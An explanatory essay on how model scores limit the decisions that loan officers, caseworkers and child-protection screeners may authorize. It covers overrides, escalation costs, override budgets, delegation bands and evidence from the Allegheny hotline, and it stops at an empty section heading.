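# When model scores limit what human decision-makers may authorize

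## How a score becomes a limit on a person's authority

In lending, insurance, home care, parole and child protection, organizations often use a statistical model to set how far an employee may go in deciding a case. A bank officer may lend up to an amount set by the applicant's credit score. An assessor may grant the level of home care that matches the answers on a form. The employee still signs the decision, but the model's output has already ruled out some decisions or made them harder to reach. A limit here means a restriction on what a person may decide, set by a model's output for that case. Unlike an ordinary ceiling, such as a rule that junior officers may lend at most $100,000, it changes from case to case.

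The model can be a points table on paper or a machine-learning system, and the question of authority is the same for both. US bank regulators use the word "model" more narrowly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a joint text of the three federal bank regulators, limits the term to complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The guidance replaced a 2011 framework. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), so older handbooks still cite documents that no longer apply.

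### From the score to the signature

In a hypothetical case, a catering company asks its bank for a $60,000 credit line, which would let it borrow up to that amount as needed. The loan officer enters the company's accounts, its years in business and the owner's credit history into a model, which returns a score of 672 on a scale where higher means safer.

A score of this kind mostly ranks applicants against one another. To learn how likely a customer with a score of 672 is to default, the bank has to calibrate the score by checking how often past customers with similar scores failed to pay. The dollar limit comes from a separate policy table, which managers write. In this bank's table, scores from 640 to 699 carry a maximum credit line of $40,000, and scores from 700 to 759 a maximum of $75,000. If the company had scored 28 points higher, the officer could have approved the full $60,000 alone.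 Managers could also raise the $40,000 maximum to $60,000 without changing the model.

Real policy tables are similar. *Retail Lending*, an examiners' handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gives the example of car loans that may run for 72 months if the loan is below 90 percent of the car's value but only 60 months if it is above. The thresholds depend on how much loss managers will tolerate. In a worked example in the OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a bank that accepts a delinquency rate of roughly 6 percent sets its cut-off at 200 points, because 5.7 percent of the borrowers above that score fell behind on payments. A bank willing to accept more delinquencies would set a lower cut-off with the same model.

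A second table lists who may approve what. In the invented bank, the officer may approve up to the model's maximum of $40,000, and a regional manager may go 25 percent above it, to $50,000. Anything higher needs a committee. An officer who thinks the full $60,000 is justified can offer $40,000 today, ask the manager for $50,000, or write up the case for the committee and wait. Passing the case upward is called escalation, and the formal application to exceed the limit in a single case is an exception request. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) describes "laddered" authorities, in which the required level of approval rises with the size of the loan, exceptions to policy, the borrower's history and the risk rating.

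The officer's authority is delegated from above. Under the rules of BCFSA, the financial regulator of British Columbia, a credit union's board keeps ultimate lending authority and may delegate it to the chief risk officer, who may delegate it further. European guidelines, which Open Risk Manual's *Credit Decision Making* reproduces, state that a lender should specify the powers and limitations of each decision-maker and of any automated model.

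The bank should record the score, the limit, the amount it approved, who approved it and, if the amount exceeded the limit, why. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, from the company behind the best-known US credit score, recommends a reason code for every departure from the score and warns against codes such as "miscellaneous", because an analyst can't learn anything from them.

### Four forms of constraint

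The $40,000 could bind the officer much more tightly than this, or hardly at all.

| Form | What the officer may do | What going above $40,000 takes |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Approve any amount within ordinary authority | Nothing beyond the decision itself |
| Default with free override | Keep the figure already in the form, or change it | A deliberate change to the entry |
| Soft limit | Approve up to $40,000 alone, and more at some cost | A written reason, or a superior's approval |
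| Hard limit | Approve up to $40,000 | The officer has no way to do it |

Advice and a free default give the officer the same formal powers, but a default takes effect if the officer does nothing. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services in Pennsylvania pre-sets some answers this way at its child-protection hotline, though the power to change them belongs to supervisors. The invented bank uses a soft limit. The limit would be hard if the software rejected any entry above $40,000 and the bank had no exception process. Assessors using Australia's home-care tool are in roughly that position.

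One bank can use several forms at once. The OCC lists four results an automated lending system can return: automatic approval, automatic refusal, a recommendation to approve, and a recommendation to refuse. Recommendations generally go to a member of staff. Most decisions on unsecured consumer loans are automatic and involve no staff.

Suppose that 100 customers get a maximum of $40,000, and that an officer who was free to exceed it would do so for ten of them, rightly in six cases and wrongly in four. If the maximum is only advice, the bank makes six good exceptions and four bad ones. Under a hard limit it makes none, so it loses the six and avoids the four. Under a soft limit the result depends on which of the ten cases the officer thinks are worth taking to the manager, and on which of those the manager approves. The model's predictions and errors are the same under all three arrangements,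 so a test of its accuracy would not show how much power the officer has or whether the officer uses it well. The Federal Reserve guidance similarly warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if people misapply it.

Some evidence suggests that the form matters in practice. Berger, Frame and Miller (2005), in *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit*, found that banks that adopted scoring made more small-business loans under $100,000, at higher average prices and with greater average risk. The effects differed between banks that used the scores as rules and banks that left room for discretion. But banks choose how to use a score, and those that choose rules may differ in other ways too.

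### Limits in one direction or both

The $40,000 is a ceiling, so it restricts only offers above that amount. If the officer distrusts the caterer and wants to offer $25,000, she can do so without asking permission. An agency might instead set a floor, letting staff grant more help than the model's figure but never less. If the officer had to grant exactly $40,000 or send the case to someone more senior, the limit would apply in both directions.

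Under a ceiling, an officer needs a manager's approval to act on good news about a customer by going above the limit, but can act on bad news alone by lending less or refusing. This is sensible if the organization fears bad approvals more than mistaken refusals. Banks usually do, because a loan that goes bad appears as a loss in the accounts and a refused customer who would have repaid does not.

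An override is a final decision that departs from what the model's output prescribes. Lenders classify overrides by the cut-off score, which the FDIC (2024), the US deposit insurer and a bank supervisor, defines as the point below which the bank will not extend credit. Refusing an applicant who meets the cut-off is a high-side override, and accepting one who falls below it is a low-side override. "High" and "low" refer to the applicant's score, not to how generous the decision is. Lenders also apply the terms to loan conditions. In Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023), a low-side override is any treatment more favorable than the algorithm's result, so the $60,000 line would count as one. The $25,000 line is a high-side override if the bank reads $40,000 as the recommended amount, but it is not an override if $40,000 is only a maximum.

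Such choices affect every statistic about overrides. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose text dates from 2007, gives three override rates, each with a different denominator. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 800 pass the cut-off. Staff refuse 40 of those 800 and accept 20 of the 200 who fail. The high-side rate is then 5 percent, the low-side rate 10 percent and the overall rate 6 percent. If the bank forbade low-side overrides, the overall rate would be 40 in 1,000, or 4 percent, even though staff could not have overridden the score for 200 of those applicants. An override rate is more informative when its denominator includes only decisions where an override was possible, which here gives 5 percent.

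The FDIC manual also sorts overrides by source. An informational override is based on facts outside the scoring process. A policy override applies a special rule that management has made for some type of application. An intuitional override substitutes judgment for the model. A high override rate therefore does not necessarily mean that staff have much discretion, because some of the overrides may result from management's policy.

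Informational overrides matter most for the argument about human judgment because they rest on private information, which is what the person knows about a case that the model does not have. Suppose the caterer signed a two-year contract with a hospital last week and the officer has read it. The accounts used in the model end in December, so improving the model's statistics would not get the contract into the score.

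### Why organizations set limits

One reason for a bank to limit loan officers' discretion, even if they sometimes know better, is that head office cannot watch them all. The Minneapolis Fed's *Small business loans, small banks and a big change in technology* (1997) explains that managers of a large bank with far-flung branches find it hard to monitor loan officers, so they may require every loan to pass financial tests that are easy to report and observe. Managers of a small bank can look at the loan itself and have less need of uniform standards. Banks also have a legal reason to be consistent, since the OCC warns that excessive overrides may be a sign of illegal discrimination.

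Saving staff time is another reason, and many bank managers prefer to send as many applications as possible through the automated route. A limit based on scores can then widen an employee's authority. *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, a randomized trial at a bank that lends to small businesses, found that credit scores made the bank's credit committees more productive and reduced managers' involvement in approving loans, according to its summary. The invented bank might send every credit line above $10,000 to the regional manager if it had no score, but with one it lets the officer approve $40,000.

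Limits also protect the organization from its own staff. An officer who decides alone can act quickly and is clearly accountable, but the OCC notes that this arrangement creates undue risk if the officer's ethics, knowledge or experience fall short. Even honest officers may let loan quality slip if their bonus depends on volume. BCFSA sees a potential conflict of interest whenever growth targets affect the performance of the person who holds lending authority. A limit only partly protects against these risks, because an officer who cannot exceed it may be able to change the data entered into the model until the output permits the loan, a practice known as input manipulation.

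A bank picks its cut-off score to reach a certain loss rate across thousands of loans, and no single officer sees how exceptions change that rate. The FDIC says that a bank that approves applicants below its cut-off "has broken its odds". Each exception may look harmless and have a good reason in the file, while together they raise the portfolio's risk considerably.

The last reason is that statistical prediction is often more accurate than unaided judgment. Before the Allegheny hotline had a model, its staff sent investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. That comparison is biased toward the model if its own scores define which cases were high-risk, as seems likely. The same review includes a firmer comparison from California, where researchers compared a predictive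 model with a checklist that caseworkers fill in by hand. Of the children whom the model placed in its top 7 percent for risk, 74.9 percent later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equal number identified by the checklist. But foster placement is an official decision, so the model may partly be predicting what agencies do. Accuracy across thousands of children also does not settle what to do when a caseworker knows something about a particular child.

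### Whether the person still decides

A limit can fail when staff override it too often, and the FDIC considers a high volume of overrides equivalent to having no cut-off score. It can also fail when staff never override it, which is harder to see from outside. FDIC examiners treat a lack of exceptions as a warning sign too, because the policy may be too vague for anyone to breach. Another possible explanation is that staff have stopped asking for exceptions. In the Minneapolis Fed's account, loans that failed head office's tests went onto special monitoring lists, which could make local staff reluctant to approve them even when they had the power to do so.

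A person who nominally decides may or may not have a real choice. Suppose three officers each give the caterer $40,000. The first has read the hospital contract and concludes that it does not justify a larger line. The second has read the same contract, which plainly does justify one, but follows the model's figure anyway. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The third is convinced that the company should have $60,000 but has eleven other files open and does not want to face the committee. A better understanding of the model might help the second officer but would not help the third, who needs an easier way to request a larger line. The bank records all three decisions as a $40,000 line within the limit, with no override.

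## Why the cost of asking changes which limits are exceeded

The third officer thinks the caterer should have $60,000 but approves $40,000 because asking the committee is too much trouble. Economists model such a choice by weighing the benefit of asking against the burden. The result depends on how the organization restrains overrides. It can make each one burdensome, cap their number, keep them within a set distance of the model's figure, or restrict only the average over many cases.

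### A price for each override

Let D be the gain from exceeding the limit in one case, counting everything that the organization wants its staff to care about. The person handling the case puts a weight a on that gain: 1 if she values it like her own money, 0 if she doesn't care at all. She expects approval with probability q. Asking costs her c, which covers the time spent on the memo, the wait, and any irritation she expects from her manager. She asks only if

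a × q × D > c

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 cases. Exceeding the limit would be worth $50 in 100 of them, $500 in another 20, and nothing in the rest. Asking costs an officer the equivalent of $100, and she expects managers to approve 80 percent of requests. If she gives these gains a weight of 1, asking is worth 0.8 × 50 = $40 to her in a small case and 0.8 × 500 = $400 in a large one, so she asks only in the 20 large cases, or 2 percent of the total. If her weight is 0.1, asking is worth only 0.1 × 0.8 × 500 = $40 to her even in a large case, so she never asks. The lower weight raises the smallest gain that would move her to ask from $125 to $1,250, though her formal right to ask is unchanged.

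Even an officer who isn't lazy can have a low weight, because the officer has to write the memo for a larger credit line, while the profit goes to the bank and the benefit goes to the caterer.

Whether the $100 cost of asking helps the bank depends partly on what it consists of. If it is working time that the bank pays for, an officer with a weight of 1 asks only about the cases the bank would want raised, because asking about a $50 case would take $100 of time for an expected gain of $40. The 20 large cases bring in an expected $8,000 for $2,000 of time, a surplus of $6,000 that the bank loses if the officer's weight is 0.1. But if the $100 is mostly dread of a bad-tempered manager, the officer's silence about the small cases saves the bank very little and costs it an expected $4,000.

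The bank could cut the cost of asking to $39, perhaps with a shorter form. The officer with a weight of 0.1 would then raise exactly the 20 large cases. A colleague with a weight of 1 would raise all 120, since a small case is worth $40 to her. The cases raised at a given cost therefore depend on the officer's weight, which the bank can't easily observe.

Whether an officer asks also depends on how likely she thinks approval is. If managers are known to approve only one request in five, asking about a $500 case is worth 0.2 × 500 = $100 even to the officer with a weight of 1. That is no more than the cost of asking, so she stops too. She may keep believing that requests aren't worth sending long after a more lenient manager has arrived, because she never sends one.

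A cost of asking can also lead officers to ask about the wrong cases. Suppose the officer with a weight of 0.1 earns a $150 commission on certain loans, one of which would lose the bank $200. Her expected benefit from asking is 0.8 × (150 − 0.1 × 200) = $104, so she asks. She still doesn't ask about loans that would gain the bank $500 but pay her no commission. The cost of asking is useful for removing weak overrides when her own stake rises and falls with D and she can judge D reasonably well, but it deters good overrides when the gain goes to other people.

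Sometimes overriding a recommendation hurts the decision-maker only if the outcome is bad. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who fears trouble for releasing a defendant against an algorithm's advice. Suppose jailing a harmless defendant counts as a loss of 1, and releasing one who reoffends or fails to appear counts as a loss of 3. A judge who minimizes expected loss releases anyone whose risk is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. If she also suffers a personal loss of 4 when she releases someone against the advice and it turns out badly, her cut-off for defendants the algorithm advises against releasing falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5 percent. She then jails a defendant whose risk she puts at 20 percent, although she would have released the same person if the algorithm had not advised against it.

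Unlike the fixed $100, this penalty does not affect a judge who is certain, and it affects her most in cases where error is likely whatever she does. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, for a given set of recommendations, a larger penalty never reduces adherence and never improves the decisions. In some settings the judge would decide better with no recommendation. Their proof assumes that, apart from the penalty, the judge and the algorithm's designer want the same outcomes. If the judge were biased toward release, fear of blame might prevent some bad releases. As one remedy, they propose that the algorithm give no recommendation where it is least certain, which leaves the judge free to use what she knows.

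### Formal and real authority

The probability of approval, q, depends on how much the manager knows. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a subordinate proposes a project to a superior, who may also investigate. The superior picks the project she likes best if she learns enough, but approves the proposal if she learns nothing, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. A regional manager with 200 requests to review may therefore have formal authority over exceptions while the loan officers have real authority. In that case q is close to 1, and the memo adds work but almost no scrutiny.

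Closer scrutiny also weakens the subordinate's reason to find anything out. If the superior becomes informed with probability E, the subordinate's return on learning more is proportional to 1 − E, since an informed superior makes her own choice. Raising E from 20 to 60 percent cuts that return in half. At the bank, a demanding approval process could therefore reduce both the number of requests and the private information behind them. An officer who expects the manager to redo the whole analysis has less reason to visit the caterer and hear about the hospital contract.

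The officer may also hold back what she does know. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate shares less with a superior who has formal authority when their aims differ widely, because the information would help the superior overrule her. When their aims are close, the superior's authority can encourage her to share it.

They also describe an alternative to prior approval, in which the subordinate goes ahead and the superior can reverse the decision later at some expense. She does so only if the loss is large enough to justify it. A bank could let the officer grant the $60,000 today and have the manager review it next week. This lowers the officer's cost of acting, and the manager bears the cost of intervening. The arrangement works better for decisions that someone can undo, such as granting a credit line that hasn't been used yet, than for a parole release.

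Aghion and Tirole caution that counting how often superiors overrule their staff measures real authority only if the count is corrected for self-censorship, because people don't make proposals they expect to be rejected. In the bank where nobody asks to exceed a limit, managers overrule no one. Real authority over credit lines then belongs to whoever wrote the policy table, even though the officers sign.

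### A fixed number of overrides

An organization could drop the memo and give each employee a quota of, say, five overrides a quarter. An override would then require no paperwork, but it would leave her one fewer for later. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how someone should use such a quota. In their model, two households compete in each period for one place in a housing program, and the default rule gives it to the needier household. A caseworker can override the rule up to K times in T periods, giving the place to the other household instead. The gain from an override is how much more that household would benefit than the needier one, or zero if it would not benefit more.

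The solution is a dynamic program, which means that one solves the last period first and works backward. In the last period, the caseworker should use a leftover override on any gain at all. In earlier periods, she should use one only if the gain is at least as large as what that override would be worth later. With τ periods left, including the present one, and k overrides in hand, the threshold is

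V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

where V is the total welfare she can expect from the remaining periods. The second term is what she can expect if she spends an override now.

When an officer has one override and two cases left, the threshold for using it is the average gain in the next case, counting cases with no gain as zero. The total gain in the bank's 1,000 cases is $15,000, so the average is $15. If cases arrive at random with those frequencies, she should use the override on a $50 gain. With four cases left the threshold is $39.82, and she should still use it. With five left it is $50.04, so she should let the $50 case pass and wait for a $500 one, even though the same request would be right later in the week, when fewer cases are left.

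The main theorem is that the rate of overriding depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their size. If every gain is ten times larger, saving an override is also worth ten times as much, so the caseworker makes the same choices. Adding the same amount to every household's benefit doesn't change those choices either, because a gain is the difference between two households' benefits.

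Unlike a free budget, a price per override makes the number of overrides depend on the size of the gains. If the bank's gains were ten times larger and asking still cost $100, the officer with a weight of 1 would raise all 120 cases instead of 20. An officer whose weight a is a tenth of a fully committed colleague's still ranks the cases in the same order, so with a free budget she makes the same overrides. If each override also needs a memo, the $100 cost returns and she again raises no cases.

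The shape of the distribution of gains determines how much a decision-maker can benefit from saving an override for later. A good decision-maker saves her overrides if most gains are modest and a few are enormous, but has little reason to wait if they are all similar. In simulations of the two-period case, Pokharel and colleagues compared two distributions with the same average benefit. The caseworker used her override in the first period about 33 percent of the time under the distribution with the thinner tail and 28 percent under the one with the fatter tail.

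They then looked at homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. When more places in transitional housing had come free in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to give shelter to a household that would normally have got transitional housing. The odds were 19 percent lower for each additional 4.4 places (one standard deviation). The odds of giving transitional housing to a household that would normally have got shelter were 10 percent higher, but that estimate is statistically weak. Caseworkers also deviated from the usual placement more often on Mondays, with odds 24 percent higher than from Tuesday to Friday.

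These data do not come close to testing the model. The caseworkers used professional judgment and had no formula to override. Pokharel and colleagues reconstructed a "default" by fitting a small decision tree to the placements, and they counted any placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override. Some of these may be ordinary decisions that the tree fails to capture. The researchers could not observe the gains, and they used vacancies as a proxy for the budget. The data therefore show that placements vary with the places available, which is plausible without any theory of budgets. They do not show that caseworkers saved overrides for the best cases or that the overrides helped anyone.

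The Monday peak is also weak evidence. Pokharel and colleagues point out that households that wait over the weekend may have different needs from those that arrive midweek. In their 20-period simulation, thin-tailed gains produced a nearly constant rate of spending, so thin tails alone would hardly explain a clear early peak.

The model also assumes that an exception is good if it produces more benefit. Every override in it moves a place from the needier household to one that would benefit more, and an agency that puts the neediest first on principle would not consider that a gain.

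### A band around the model's figure

The invented bank's regional manager may exceed the model's maximum by up to 25 percent. Limits of this kind are the subject of optimal delegation theory, which goes back to work by the economist Bengt Holmström in the 1970s. In this theory, a principal relies on an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot pay the agent according to what she decides and can only choose which decisions to permit. The agent then picks the permitted decision she likes best.

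A standard textbook case, put into dollars, shows how wide the band should be. Among customers with a given score, the right credit line is equally likely to be anywhere from $20,000 to $60,000, and the model's figure is the average, $40,000. The officer knows the right amount for each customer but always wants to lend $5,000 more. The harm from an error grows with its square. The best cap is then

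model's figure + half the range − bias

which comes to 40,000 + 20,000 − 5,000 = $55,000. Below the cap, the bank puts up with an extra $5,000 on every loan in return for the officer's knowledge. The cap binds for customers whose right amount is above $50,000. Their right amounts average $55,000, so the cap is correct for them on average.

The best cap falls to $45,000 with a bias of $15,000 and to $40,000 with a bias of $20,000. With the larger bias, the officer has no discretion left, because she would want at least $40,000 for every customer. The band also narrows if the model improves. If the right amounts ran only from $30,000 to $50,000, the officer would have less information that the model lacks, and the best cap for a bias of $5,000 would be $45,000.

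A single unbroken range is not always the best set of permitted decisions. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which it is, and shows that these conditions hold when the agent's preferences are sufficiently close to the principal's. The direction of the bias also matters. A cap restrains an officer who is too generous but does nothing to correct one who is too cautious, who needs a floor.

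Often the bank won't know the size of the bias. According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018), if large errors hurt the bank disproportionately, the best policy is one cap for everybody, even though the bank could learn something by letting officers choose between different degrees of discretion.

The textbook case also assumes that the officer learns what she knows without effort. Ball and Gao (2024) study an agent who has to make an effort to learn, and find that the principal may do better to leave a gap in the permitted range, because the gap makes staying ignorant less attractive. For instance, a bank might forbid the middling amount that an officer would grant without looking into the customer's affairs, so that she has to find out whether the customer deserves more or less.

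A band and a price block nearly opposite kinds of override. The $100 cost of asking blocks overrides with small gains but allows those with large gains if the officer cares enough. A band allows small departures without questions and blocks large ones, however strong the reason, unless there is another route such as the committee.

Experiments suggest that people like even very narrow bands. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Participants could stake their bonus on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew to be off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, 32 percent of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with 76 percent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.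 Another group could overrule the model completely in 10 of the 20 cases, which amounts to an override budget, and 73 percent of them chose it.

The second study, with 816 participants, varied the width of the band.

| Permitted adjustment | Share choosing the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
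| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

People found the option to adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles almost as attractive as the option to adjust by up to 10, and they did not use the full range they were allowed. In a third study, participants who could adjust by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could adjust freely. In a second round of forecasts, participants randomly offered the restricted option made smaller errors than those offered the unrestricted one.

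The studies are good evidence about what makes people accept a model, but they don't establish that a token band is enough to keep staff content and forecasts accurate. The participants saw only the nine facts about each student that the model used, so a tight band was unlikely to prevent a good override. Dietvorst and colleagues say that tight limits may not improve accuracy when forecasters know something important that the model doesn't. The participants were also choosing whether to rely on a model for a bonus of at most a few dollars, whereas a loan officer usually has no such choice. The studies therefore don't establish how much room a person with private information needs.

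### A constraint on the average

The last approach sets no limits on single cases. In *Selecting Applicants*, Frankel (2021) considers a firm whose manager hires a fixed share of a large pool of applicants. The firm sees each applicant's test score. The manager also forms an impression at the interview, and she likes some applicants for reasons unrelated to their quality. Frankel shows that, under certain conditions, the firm does best to let her choose freely as long as the average score of those hired reaches a set minimum, rather than let her hire anyone without restriction or make her hire the top scorers.

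With a minimum average score of 70, for example, a manager who is very impressed by a few applicants with scores below 50 can hire them if she also hires more high scorers and fewer people in the middle. She doesn't have to write a memo, but each low scorer leaves her less room for others, so she has to give up other choices she would have liked to make. This gives her a reason to save the room for the applicants she believes in most.

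How high the minimum should be depends on how much of the manager's opinion is knowledge. In Frankel's main case, where quality, signals and biases all follow normal distributions, one can compare applicants with the same test score and split the variation in her opinions into a part K that comes from information and a part B that comes from bias. If she rates one applicant a point higher than another, the firm should expect that applicant to be better by

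K / (K + B)

of a point. With K = 3 and B = 1, that is 0.75. If B rises to 3, it drops to 0.5. The more biased or less informed she is, the higher the minimum average should be. In the extreme, the firm simply hires the top scorers.

Frankel finds conditions under which the firm's best policy is to set one minimum average test score for all managers' hires, even if it doesn't know exactly how informed or biased each manager is. Managers with strong opinions, whether from knowledge or from bias, make hires whose average score is right at the minimum. Those with little information and little bias stay above it voluntarily, because the test is the best guide they have. The result requires that the manager's favorites be better on average than the applicants she passes over. If she tended to prefer worse applicants, the firm would do better to choose at random among people with the same score.

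The theory assumes very many applicants, but the minimum average still achieved much of the possible benefit in simulations with as few as 12 applicants, where the firm hired a third of them. It also did better than a separate quota for each range of scores.

A bank could apply the idea to credit lines. Suppose an officer may approve ten lines this month, and their average score must be at least 690. If the other nine customers average 692, she can include a caterer who scores 672 without asking permission, because the average is exactly 690. If the other nine averaged 691, she would have to refuse the caterer or drop someone else, for reasons unrelated to the caterer's business. Making one person's outcome depend on other people's scores may be tolerable in hiring, where applicants already compete for a fixed number of jobs. It is much harder to defend in parole or child protection, where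 each person is entitled to a decision based on the facts of their own case. An average is also only as reliable as the scores in it, and an officer who can alter the inputs can meet any minimum.

### What each restraint takes for granted

The four approaches make different assumptions about what the person wants and what she knows.

| Restraint | Assumption about her aims | Assumption about her knowledge | What happens if the assumptions fail |
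|---|---|---|---|
| Price per override | She shares in the gain | She can estimate the gain in each case | She keeps quiet about good exceptions, or asks only for those that pay her |
| Fixed budget | She wants the largest total gain | She can also judge what later cases will bring | She spends the budget on favorites, or too early |
| Band | Her bias is moderate and its direction is known | She knows the right amount better than the model does | The band blocks large justified exceptions, or permits small unjustified ones |
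| Minimum average | Her biases vary, but her favorites are better on average | She can rank cases that have the same score | She fills her room for exceptions with poor choices |

An organization that mainly fears favoritism has reason to prefer a band or a minimum average, since both limit the damage without anyone having to detect bias in a particular case. If the main problem is that staff gain nothing from a good exception, a budget is better than a price, as long as using the budget takes almost no effort. A band doesn't suit the caterer's case well, because $60,000 is more than the regional manager may approve.

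None of the four helps an officer with automation bias, who believes that D is zero and would not ask even if asking were free.

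## What a supervisor's approval requirement does to decisions

Staff attempt fewer overrides when they need approval, because asking takes effort. The requirement also brings in a second person, who may see something the first one missed. Researchers have measured the combined effect at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania and in a European bank's mortgage business.

### The Allegheny hotline

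When someone reports a concern about a child to Allegheny County's hotline, staff called screeners decide whether to send an investigator to the family. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges physical or sexual abuse. The county may close other reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, without an investigation. The office makes more than 80 decisions a day.

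Since August 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given most calls a score from 1 to 20. The original version combined two models. One estimated the chance that the county would remove the child from home, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. Each step on the scale covered a twentieth of past cases, so a 20 meant the riskiest 5 percent. Screeners saw the highest score that either model gave any child on the call.

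If the removal model scored any child 18 or higher, the display also showed the label "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the call had to be investigated. Despite the name, this was a soft limit, because a screener could still close the case with a supervisor's approval. Screeners needed approval only when they decided not to investigate a family with this label, and could investigate a low-scoring family without asking anyone.

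*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared decisions from the 19 months before the tool with those from its first 17 months. The comparison left out calls with no score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 calls in which a screener had a choice. The share investigated stayed at around 45 percent, probably because the county investigates as many families as it has staff for, but investigations of high-scoring families became more common.

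A software fault caused some database queries to return zeros where the county's records held real entries, so the tool calculated some scores from wrong inputs. Most of the errors were small, but some added or removed a mandatory flag. The errors made the data more useful because the researchers later recalculated the correct scores and could compare screeners' decisions with both the scores they saw and the correct ones.

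| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Should have had a flag, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Should have had a flag, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Displayed a flag, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Displayed a flag in error | 57% |

Screeners closed a third of flagged calls without investigating, although each closure needed a supervisor's approval. If they had always followed the screen, they would have investigated nearly all of them. They were also somewhat less likely to investigate when the flag was wrong.

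Calls with scores that were too low give stronger evidence against blind compliance. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60 percent of the calls whose true score was higher and around 30 percent of the others. Investigators then accepted more than half of the families with scores that were too low for services, compared with 15 percent of the rest. Investigators do not see the score, so their decisions are a fairly independent check on the screeners' judgment.

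The same result may not hold elsewhere. The study is retrospective, and the fault did not occur at random. Many screeners had learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read the raw records, which they could still open. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff who start work after a tool arrives may not have the same skill. A false zero is also unusually easy to catch, since anyone who looks at the family's file can see the entries that the model missed. Screeners would have had much more trouble catching an error in the file itself or in the weights that the model gives to correct facts.

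### How many flags supervisors overrode

In an earlier paper that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites, Chouldechova and colleagues (2018) reported that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory cases. The 66 percent in the table implies about a third.

Different denominators could account for the gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues dropped the 19 percent of calls that the law required the county to investigate, and then the 19 percent of the remaining calls that concerned families already under investigation. If flagged calls fell into these groups at the same rates, screeners could override the flag in about 66 of every 100 flagged calls. Closing 34 percent of those 66 would mean closing about 22 percent of all flagged calls.

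The measured level of overriding also depends on which calls are counted. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later and larger analysis by the same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, covers 23,626 calls. Screeners investigated 77 percent of the calls that should have had a flag and closed 23 percent, even though the analysis again left out calls where screeners had no choice. The investigation rate for all calls was also higher in this sample, at 57 percent after the tool arrived. But investigation of calls that should have had a flag rose by nearly the same amount in both samples, by 12 points in the larger one, from 65 to 77 percent, and by 13 points in the smaller one.

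All these figures count only closures that went through, so they leave out requests that a supervisor refused and those that a screener considered but never made.

### Believing the flag or avoiding the request

The score, the flag and the approval requirement all began on the same day, so the rise of 12 or 13 points can't be attributed to the requirement alone. The software fault partly separates their effects, because it wrongly removed the flag from some high-risk calls and let screeners close them without a supervisor's approval. Screeners still investigated these calls about as often as those that kept their flags.

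That could mean that the requirement did very little, or that its effect was hidden because the calls that lost their flags seem to have been riskier than average. Fogliato and colleagues used a regression to compare calls with the same corrected score, type of allegation, screener and month, allowing for scores being too high or too low. They estimated that a missing flag lowered the odds of investigation by about 20 percent, or roughly four percentage points at an investigation rate of 77 percent.

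A false flag seems to have had a larger effect. Wrongly flagged calls had about twice the odds of being investigated as calls whose scores were also too high but had no flag. When the county investigated these wrongly flagged families, it was less likely to offer services or reopen an old case, so some of the extra investigations were probably unnecessary. Fogliato and colleagues read this as a slight tendency toward automation bias where closing a call needed approval. The evidence is thin because their sample contains only 41 wrongly flagged calls, and the margin of error just includes no effect. If the earlier figure of 57 percent rests on a similar number of calls, it could easily be 15 points too high or too low, so its difference from 66 percent may be chance.

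Even if the effect is real, it may not be automation bias. Like the loan officer who did not want to face the committee, a screener may see that a flag is wrong and investigate anyway to avoid taking the case to her supervisor.

Interviews suggest that this happens at least sometimes. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues (2022) that they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback. But they also described piecing together what was happening in a family from the details of the allegation, and using that account to decide whether to rely on the score. Interviews cannot show how many investigations took place only because closing the call was more work.

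### Defaults in both directions

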